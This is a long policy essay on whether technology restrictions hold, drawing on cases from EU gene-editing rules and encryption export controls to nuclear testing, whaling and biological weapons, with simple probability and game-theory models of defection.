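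The biotech industry argued that gene editing differed little from such mutations, Reuters reported in *Top EU court* (2018). Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations argued that herbicide-resistant varieties made with the newer techniques were as dangerous as crops with foreign genes. On 25 July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the directive covered gene-edited plants. It reasoned that editing could achieve the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties "at a rate out of all proportion" to the older methods, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018). An exemption would therefore have undermined the directive's purpose of avoiding harm to health and the environment.

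The judges' ruling closed a possible workaround and changed the legal status of plants that were already growing. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Professor Jansson, who had grown a gene-edited cabbage, as saying on the day of the ruling, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." He wondered whether he had to remove the cabbage.

The ruling was hard to enforce because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from one with the same DNA sequence that arose naturally or through ordinary breeding. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the existing rules were not fit for some edited plants, and in July 2023 it proposed new rules. The Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025, as Managing IP reported in *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. They adopted the law on 17 June 2026.

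The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law exempts them from the GMO rules. For targeted mutations, developers may:

- replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) at a time
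- delete any number of nucleotides
- make no more than three such changes in each protein-coding sequence.

Developers may also insert longer stretches of DNA from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop. A plant can have up to 20 changes in total per copy of its genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, could have 120.

Tolerance to herbicides or production of a known insecticide disqualifies a plant, however small the edit. These are the main traits that companies built into older GM crops, so a developer cannot avoid the GMO rules by using editing to recreate the most familiar GM products. Plants with either trait, and any whose changes exceed the limits, belong in category 2 and still need authorisation, tracing and labels. Member states can also refuse to let farmers grow them.

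Category 1 plants need no case-by-case risk assessment, and food made from them needs no special label. Seed bags must still be labelled, a public database will list the varieties, and organic farmers may not use them, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Greenpeace Hungary and two other groups say that 94 per cent of the plants that can be classified could fall into category 1, as Ancsy (2026) reported in *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben*. If so, the exemption will cover nearly all of the new technology.

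The EU's new genomic plant law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and the European Commission must adopt detailed procedures before then. The old rules will cover every edited plant until that date, ten years after the court's decision. Companies elsewhere already sell, or are close to selling, crops such as low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

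Opponents are trying to have the law annulled. The campaign site GMWatch reported in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia has sued the Parliament and Council. It also reported that Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, a German organic plant-breeding association, has brought a separate case with others. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, from Austria's GMO-free food sector, urges Austria to support the Slovak case in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026).

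Crops with genes from species they could not cross with still fall under the older GMO rules, which legislators saw no need to change for now. The reform also does not cover edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. GMWatch, which opposes the new law, agrees that the industry has failed to undo the rules on existing GMOs. The exemption may help those rules last, since companies that can sell edited crops have less reason to spend money fighting for older GMOs.

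### Telling the two apart

A substitute meets the need without reproducing what a restriction's supporters object to, while a workaround reproduces it. What they object to may not be what the rule names. The Bush policy dealt with federal money, but its supporters objected to destroying embryos. Creating a new embryonic cell line with private money still destroyed an embryo, whereas reprogramming a skin cell did not. Similarly, a company that trains its own AI model on the answers of a restricted one, a method known as distillation, is using a workaround because its model gains much of the restricted capability.

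Some alternatives are partly substitutes and partly workarounds. HCFCs, for example, replaced CFCs but still send some chlorine into the stratosphere, whereas a pump-action spray does the job of an aerosol can without sending any.

People disagree about whether gene-edited crops are a substitute for GM crops because they object to GM crops for different reasons. Someone worried about genes from other species could accept an edited potato that resists disease as a substitute, while someone opposed to any direct alteration of a plant's DNA would consider it another GM crop. A third person, worried mainly about herbicide use, would want to know what the plant does. The 2018 court ruling was closest to the second view, and the 2026 law combines the first and third.

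An alternative has to be good enough and cheap enough for people to use it. DuPont had candidates to replace CFCs by the late 1970s, but its customers had no reason to pay more for a new refrigerant while CFCs were legal.

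## Can a restriction hold when others can build the same thing?

DuPont needed a worldwide limit on CFCs to create a market for its replacements, and the Montreal Protocol's trade measures left companies little to gain by moving abroad. Few restrictions are that broad, and whether a narrower one holds depends on how many countries, firms or people can build the technology and how many of them the restriction covers.

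### How the odds change with numbers

Suppose N actors can build a restricted technology, and each has the same chance p of going ahead in any one year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This table uses a p of 2 per cent.

| Capable actors | At least one goes ahead within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 45% |
| 30 | 45% | over 99% |
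| 300 | over 99% | almost certain |

Extra years add risk in the same way as extra actors. Three actors over ten years carry the same risk as thirty actors in one year, because both give thirty opportunities to defect. To keep the risk that at least one of thirty actors defects below 10 per cent over a decade, each actor's yearly chance of defecting would have to be below about 0.035 per cent, or one in 2,850.

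A treaty can cover most of these actors and still achieve little if those that most want the technology stay out. Suppose 30 countries each have a 2 per cent chance of going ahead in a given year, and 25 of them join a treaty that cuts their chance to 0.1 per cent. If the other five stay at 2 per cent, the chance that at least one country goes ahead that year falls from 45 per cent to 12 per cent. But if those five stayed out because they wanted the technology, and each has a 10 per cent chance, the figure is 42 per cent.

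Real decisions are seldom independent. A war or a cheap new method can tempt everyone at once. Suppose nobody is tempted in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each actor has a 20 per cent chance of going ahead. Each actor's average chance is still 2 per cent a year, but the yearly chance that at least one of thirty goes ahead is 10 per cent instead of 45. The restriction will probably last longer, but when it fails, about six actors will go ahead together.

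Actors also react to each other. China's first nuclear test in 1964 strengthened the case for a bomb in India, and India's test in 1974 did the same in Pakistan. Punishing a defector can discourage others from following. Even actors with the same goals may judge the benefits differently, and the one who overrates them most is most likely to act. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

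The formula also treats a restriction as broken as soon as anybody goes ahead. That makes sense for a computer program, since one release can supply the whole world, but much less sense for whaling, where a lone defector adds only its own catch.

### The fear of losing a race

How likely an actor is to go ahead depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. For example, two governments, A and B, might each have to decide whether to build a dangerous technology or hold back. In the table, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and A's payoff comes first.

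| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

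The game changes if a lone builder does worse than it would under mutual restraint, perhaps because the technology endangers its maker or because trading partners would cut it off. Suppose mutual restraint is now worth 4 to each side and building alone only 3. If B holds back, A's best choice is to hold back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

Mutual building is also stable in a stag hunt, because neither side wants to be the only one without the technology. With these payoffs, A expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing if they distrust each other. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, although the German effort never came close to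 producing one.

Inspection can make restraint stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the chance that B catches A cheating early enough to build the technology too. Cheating gives A a payoff of 4 if B misses it and 2 if B catches it in time, for an average of 4 − 2q. When q is above one half, that average is less than the 3 A gets from restraint.

More generally, q, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, has to exceed (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from building alone, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual building. Inspectors therefore have to be more reliable when building alone is worth more. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch a cheat in time more than seven times out of eight.

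### Strong encryption

Encryption software was very easy to copy. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators looked into whether he had broken the export rules for about three years, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

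The US government generally let companies export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Americans could get a 128-bit version of Netscape's web browser, but the export version used 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

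The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Others did not need to copy American work. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free encryption library that later became OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. In 1999, a survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

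American software companies complained that export controls cost them sales to foreign competitors without keeping strong encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the government let them export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

US export controls slowed the use of strong encryption, since many people abroad used whatever came with their browser. They also left weak encryption in old software. In 2015, fifteen years after the government stopped requiring export-grade keys, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them. But the controls could not stop anyone who wanted strong encryption from getting it, and those were the people whose messages the government most wanted to read.

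### Nuclear weapons

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon has also spread. Toby Ord documents how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, in work covered by Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They had a credible design by 1967.

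The harder part of building a bomb is getting the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that uranium bombs require, and weapon designers usually want about 90 per cent. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to extract it from the used fuel. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the sites that produced these materials. Such plants are expensive, and they have few enough suppliers for governments to monitor.

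Roughly three dozen states have started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most abandoned it. Nine states have weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. Since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first weapon. If about 30 unarmed states could have done so in that time, each had roughly a 0.2 per cent chance per year of building one, a tenth of the figure in the first table.

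In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. Restraint is harder to agree on when one side already has the weapon, because the other side would have to stop while it was behind.

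Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty let five states keep their weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons, so the countries the treaty failed to restrain are largely the ones that most wanted them.

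Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian material does not go missing. They did not detect Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the agency introduced stronger inspection powers in countries that agreed to them. National intelligence agencies find some of what inspectors miss. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been working for the CIA fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down its weapons programme.

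The United States could apply that pressure because Taiwan depended on it for protection. American security guarantees also reduced the demand for nuclear weapons in West Germany, Japan and South Korea. South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and backed down when Washington threatened the alliance. Such promises only work if governments believe them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances in 1994 from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

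Nobody can say exactly how much each of these measures contributed, because countries often had several reasons to stop. But scarce materials make the other measures more effective, since a government that needs years and a large plant to build a bomb gives its rivals time to notice and its allies time to offer protection or threaten to withdraw it.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the best-known case of a country that supposedly gave up a weapon on its own. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and within decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the armies fighting the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took power in the early 1600s, then restricted the gun trade.

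In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described how Japan's shoguns brought gunsmiths under central control, required official approval for gun orders and gradually approved fewer. He thought Japan could do this because it was hard to invade, its large warrior class resented a weapon that let a peasant kill a samurai, and swords had great symbolic value. Perrin hoped readers would see that a society could choose to abandon a technology.

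Historians have objected that Japan never gave up the gun. Regional lords kept arsenals, and samurai still studied gunnery. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has described villagers using guns throughout the period to protect their crops from boar and deer. Some of the shoguns' controls limited who could have a gun and how they could use it. Peace also explains much of the fall in production. After the government crushed the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, so armies had little reason to buy more guns.

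Improvement of the weapons did stall. Japanese smiths were still making matchlocks in the 1850s, by which time European armies had moved on to better firing mechanisms and rifled barrels. The slowdown of about 250 years was therefore a real lag in military technology, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can persuade people to stop using a technology.

The shoguns could accept that lag because they had subdued their rivals at home and no foreign power was threatening to invade. Restricting foreign trade also made it harder for a rebellious lord to buy weapons abroad. But in 1853, American warships arrived to demand access to Japanese ports. The shogunate and the regional lords then hurried to buy and make modern guns, and the shogunate fell in 1868.

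### Commercial whaling

Nearly every country has stopped commercial whaling, and the few that continue catch far fewer whales than before. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments had set up in 1946 to manage the industry, voted by 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. Under its rules, a member could still keep whaling by objecting within 90 days, issuing permits to kill whales for research, or leaving the commission.

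Norway objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling. It paused its commercial hunt after 1987 and resumed it under the objection in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling. Japan then issued permits to catch whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic permits were not for scientific research.

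The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* shows that the rule restrained Japan for a time. Japan's Antarctic catch fell from 1,941 whales in 1986/87 to 273 the next season, the first under research permits, but rose to 866 by 2005/06.

Including those 866, Japan, Norway and Iceland killed about 1,900 whales in the 2005 seasons. Whalers took nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission* (2024). Meat and oil production fell even more steeply, because about nine in ten of the whales killed in 2005 were minkes, a relatively small species.

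Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and limited itself to its own waters, as VnExpress reported in *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission*. Leaving let Japan drop the pretence of research, but it did not lead to a larger hunt. In 2025 its offshore fleet caught 293 whales, according to ORCA's *Japan’s 2025 whaling season*, less than a quarter of the number Japan killed for research in the 2005 seasons. The fleet also fell short of its quotas for sei and minke whales.

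Weak demand explains much of this. Whale meat was once a cheap source of protein in Japan, but annual consumption has fallen from a peak of 233,000 tons in 1962 to around 2,000 tons as people turned to other meats, according to ABC News' *Fresh fin whale meat is auctioned for the first time in decades*. Asia News Network's *Whaling industry struggling after 3 years of commercial whaling* reported that the meat sold for ¥2.8 billion wholesale in fiscal 2021, while the industry received ¥5.1 billion in subsidies. Without the subsidies, the hunt might have ended already.

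Norway is a cleaner test, because its objection to the whaling moratorium makes its hunt legal and its government sets generous quotas. In 2026 its whalers caught 418 minke whales out of a permitted 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). They took about 2,000 a year before the moratorium. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that the Norwegian government blames the low catch on a lack of recruits and better earnings in fishing.

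The whaling moratorium still mattered despite weak demand. Japan's catch fell sharply once the rule applied to it, and ending most commercial hunting left fewer suppliers and fewer customers used to eating whale. It is difficult to separate the rule's effect from the decline that had already begun. By 1982, whalers had also killed too many of the larger whales to sustain the catches of the 1960s.

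Japan was Iceland's largest market for whale meat, and most of the 2,500 tons that a Japanese company imported from Iceland in 2023 remained unsold two years later, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Will Japanese Protectionism Sink Icelandic Whaling?*. Icelandic whalers went out again in June 2026. In September the government promised to submit a bill in February to ban whaling permanently. The ban would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries with commercial whaling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026).

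At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Grenada withdrew a resolution drafted by Antigua and Barbuda that would have opened a path to resuming commercial whaling (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). Countries that do not hunt whales lose little by keeping the moratorium. Norway hunts commercially despite the moratorium, but its catch gives it no advantage that other countries must match, so they have not raced to follow.

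### Does restricted work move abroad?

The arithmetic assumes that actors outside a restriction can carry on without those inside it. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked on AI Impacts' case studies, doubts that they usually can when the work is inventing new things. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which are hard to build up because they need educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it typically does not reappear in another country. He also expects countries that flout international norms to have trouble attracting the people needed to rebuild one.

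Heninger thinks something like this may have happened after the American government broke up the Bell telephone system in the 1980s. The research community at Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor, fragmented, and some technologies may never have appeared as a result. This is hard to confirm because nobody can list the missing inventions or show that another laboratory did not produce them later.

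Some cases in this history fit his argument poorly. American stem cell researchers with foreign partners kept working under the federal funding limits, and the method for reprogramming skin cells came from Kyoto. Programmers in dozens of countries wrote encryption software without an American cluster. Those fields already had skilled people in several places, and encryption needed little more than a computer. His argument is stronger for work that depends on costly equipment and many specialists in one place.

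Heninger also thinks it is much easier to prevent a technology's invention than its spread, because once it exists, other countries have a design to follow and know that it works. An early restriction may therefore have to cover only a few places, while one that comes after a working version exists has to cover everyone able to copy it.

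## What happens when a government wants the technology or runs it?

Governments impose most restrictions on technology, but they also build and buy it, and two conditions affect whether they will restrain themselves. They are reluctant to give up a technology that leaders consider vital to national security while a rival might continue. They can stop more easily when they are the only developer or customer, because one decision can end the work and no company will carry it on. People often confuse these conditions because many weapons programmes meet both.

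| Case | Did leaders think it vital to security? | Was the government the only developer or customer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, US, 1949–50 | Yes | Yes | Restraint failed within months |
| Landmines, states near Russia, 2025–26 | Yes | Armies were the main customers | Five states left the treaty |
| Nuclear test explosions, US, since 1992 | The weapons, but not the tests | Yes | Pause has held so far |
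| Civil nuclear explosions, US, 1961–73 | No | Yes | Stopped and never revived |
| Biological weapons, US, 1969 | No | Yes | Stopped openly |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1970s–80s | Yes | Yes | Expanded in secret |

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Some physicists and officials then called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

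At the end of October the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission met under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly because nobody yet had a working design. Six thought that the United States should never build one, and that its atomic bombs could deter the Soviet Union from using one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

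The commission voted three to two against the programme. The military chiefs argued that the country could not tolerate a Soviet hydrogen bomb without having one itself. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and he announced that day that work would continue.

Truman knew that the Soviet Union could build atomic bombs, but he had no solid evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb project. The project did exist, and Soviet physicists had been studying the problem for several years. They had also learned about early American ideas through Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who had spied for Moscow. British police arrested him two days after Truman's decision.

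Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted would probably have failed. Even so, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up quickly, relying on large atomic bombs in the meantime. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. But York was writing with hindsight, and Truman had to decide without knowing how far the Soviets had got.

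### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. They had not agreed on inspections or on how long the pause would last. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which was not part of the talks, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

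In July 1961, during a crisis over the status of Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov objected and Khrushchev rebuked him. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August, blaming Western threats and French tests, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months. The largest, on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

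The United States tested underground within two weeks, but did not start a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had gained a lead by preparing in secret while the talks went on. In March 1962 President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The following year the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without visiting each other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

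In 1960 and 1961, during the nuclear testing moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen hydronuclear experiments, in which a small amount of bomb material briefly sustains a chain reaction. Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. Officials did not count them as weapons tests, but people have disputed ever since whether such experiments break a test ban.

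### Leaving the landmine treaty

Truman and Khrushchev acted without knowing exactly what the other side was doing, but the countries that left the landmine treaty knew that Russia was using mines. The treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Russia never joined, and it has laid huge numbers of these mines in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022.

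On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland's government announced the same intention two weeks later. Under the treaty, a country leaves six months after giving formal notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

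Finland had joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012 and had then destroyed about a million mines. A country that destroys its stockpile can still make such a simple weapon, so the treaty depended on members continuing to believe that they could defend themselves without mines. Better inspections would not have kept these countries in the treaty, because the rival they feared was openly using mines and had never agreed to give them up.

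Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty, which diplomats had negotiated in Oslo. Its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, and banning landmines had long been part of its foreign policy. Ukraine needed mines most urgently but could not leave in the usual way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this.

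### Why American nuclear tests stopped

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992, although its leaders still regard nuclear weapons as vital. The law behind the pause is weak. Congress prohibited underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* shows that this wording remains in the statute, but the prohibition lapsed when India and Pakistan tested in 1998.

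The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. The US pause in nuclear testing has therefore continued mainly because successive presidents chose to keep it.

One reason is that the government can check its weapons in other ways. It combines computer simulation with laboratory work and subcritical experiments, in which the nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction. The United States carried out 34 of these experiments between 1992 and May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration requested $4.2 billion for the research programme that includes this work. The 2020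 edition of the report says that every annual review since 2003 had found that the country could rely on its weapons without explosive tests.

Stopping nuclear tests also preserved an American advantage. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Soviet ones and 45 Chinese ones. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that new tests would help Russia and China catch up. The pause did not leave any rival without a bomb, as the Baruch Plan would have, because all three countries had working weapons by the 1990s.

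Being able to detect tests makes the pause in nuclear testing easier to trust. The test ban treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates, detecting vibrations in the ground, sea and air and checking for radioactive material. The network may miss very small explosions or fail to distinguish them from earthquakes and chemical blasts. Short-notice inspections would help, but governments cannot request them until the treaty takes effect.

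The United States has kept the ability to resume nuclear testing. Officials aim to be ready for a full test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and a 2011 government report estimated that a very simple test for political purposes would take six to ten months. This readiness makes the pause easier for American leaders to accept, because they could end it if a rival gained an advantage, but it also makes the pause easier to end for other reasons.

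### The call to resume tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) notes that President Putin had recently announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. Those were tests of delivery systems, not nuclear explosions. Three days after Trump's post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions either. Earlier that year Brandon Williams, the head of the nuclear weapons agency, had told Congress, "I would not advise testing" (Giacomo, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025).

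In February 2026 the administration gave a different explanation when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that both countries deny conducting tests.

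The main evidence against China is a magnitude 2.75 tremor at Lop Nur, its test site, on 22 June 2020, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan around 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said there was very little chance that it was anything but an explosion, but independent experts were not immediately convinced, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, said the network had recorded two tiny events that day, too small for its data alone to identify the cause. The Hoover Institution notes that Yeaw may have had other information.

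The meaning of testing "on an equal basis" depends on which accusation the administration uses as its standard. American officials have long suspected Russia of hydronuclear experiments, and matching those might mean yields of up to about two kilograms of TNT. Yeaw put the alleged Chinese explosion at ten tons or more, about 5,000 times as large. In a 2012 report, the National Research Council found that tests of one to a hundred tons could help all three countries modernise their arsenals and develop low-yield weapons. It thought fundamentally new strategic weapons would probably require several much larger tests.

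The administration argues that the United States should match its rivals' testing, and has not claimed that American weapons need explosive tests. Its argument could lose its force if both sides could show that they were not testing. In 2023 the United States said it was open to an arrangement in which countries would take radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments. In October 2026 the administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). On 30 September, the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to help it recognise small nuclear tests.

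Congress has not settled the issue of explosive nuclear testing. In her *Member Day Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee* (2026), Dina Titus, who represents part of Las Vegas, asked for a ban on explosive tests. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, some Republican Senate offices considered a measure to prepare for extremely low-yield tests, but the Senate committee took up no amendments on testing.

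In October 2026, a year after Trump's post, the United States had not resumed explosive tests. Daryl Kimball, who campaigns for the test ban, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no country was openly violating it. The last confirmed nuclear explosion was North Korea's in September 2017. By January 2026 the world had gone longer without one than at any time since 1945, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (2026).

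However, other limits on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November, former NATO official William Alberque put the chance of a breakthrough at "near zero" (Cook, 2026, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*).

### Project Plowshare

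In the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to find out whether nuclear explosions could also have civilian uses, such as digging harbours and canals or releasing natural gas from rock. It carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. A 1962 test blew a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert and spread radioactive fallout across several states.

The work never produced anything that customers wanted. The commission dropped a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska in 1962, after local Inupiat people and biologists objected. The 1963 test ban made large excavations harder because it prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders. Three later tests released gas, but it contained radioactive material and no company sold it to the public.

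Gas companies had helped to run those tests, but they could not continue alone because American law did not let private firms own nuclear explosives. The government could therefore end the programme by cutting its funding, and did so in 1977. Demand for energy was high, but even the Arab oil embargo, which began five months after the last test, did not revive the project. In 1974 Colorado, the site of that test, voted to require a referendum before any further nuclear explosion there. Companies later learned to release gas from similar rock by hydraulic fracturing instead.

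In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas lists features that seem to have helped countries abandon technologies unilaterally. They include strong ownership by a single institution and long development with no profitable uses along the way, and the American Plowshare program had both. But a single owner may also choose to continue. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred civil nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988, some to put out fires at gas wells. Soviet planners could ignore most of the pressure that American officials faced from voters, local opponents and companies that could not sell the gas Plowshare produced.

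### Biological weapons

The same difference mattered more for biological weapons, which spread disease or toxins. The United States had developed them since the Second World War, but President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, citing their unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable effects. His advisers also saw little military need for them, since nuclear weapons could deter an attack. They worried that American research might help poorer countries acquire a cheap way to kill many people. The army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973.

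The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and helped bring it into force in 1975. The treaty bans developing or possessing such weapons but has no inspection system. At about the same time, Soviet leaders greatly expanded their own programme. Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, ran much of it. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

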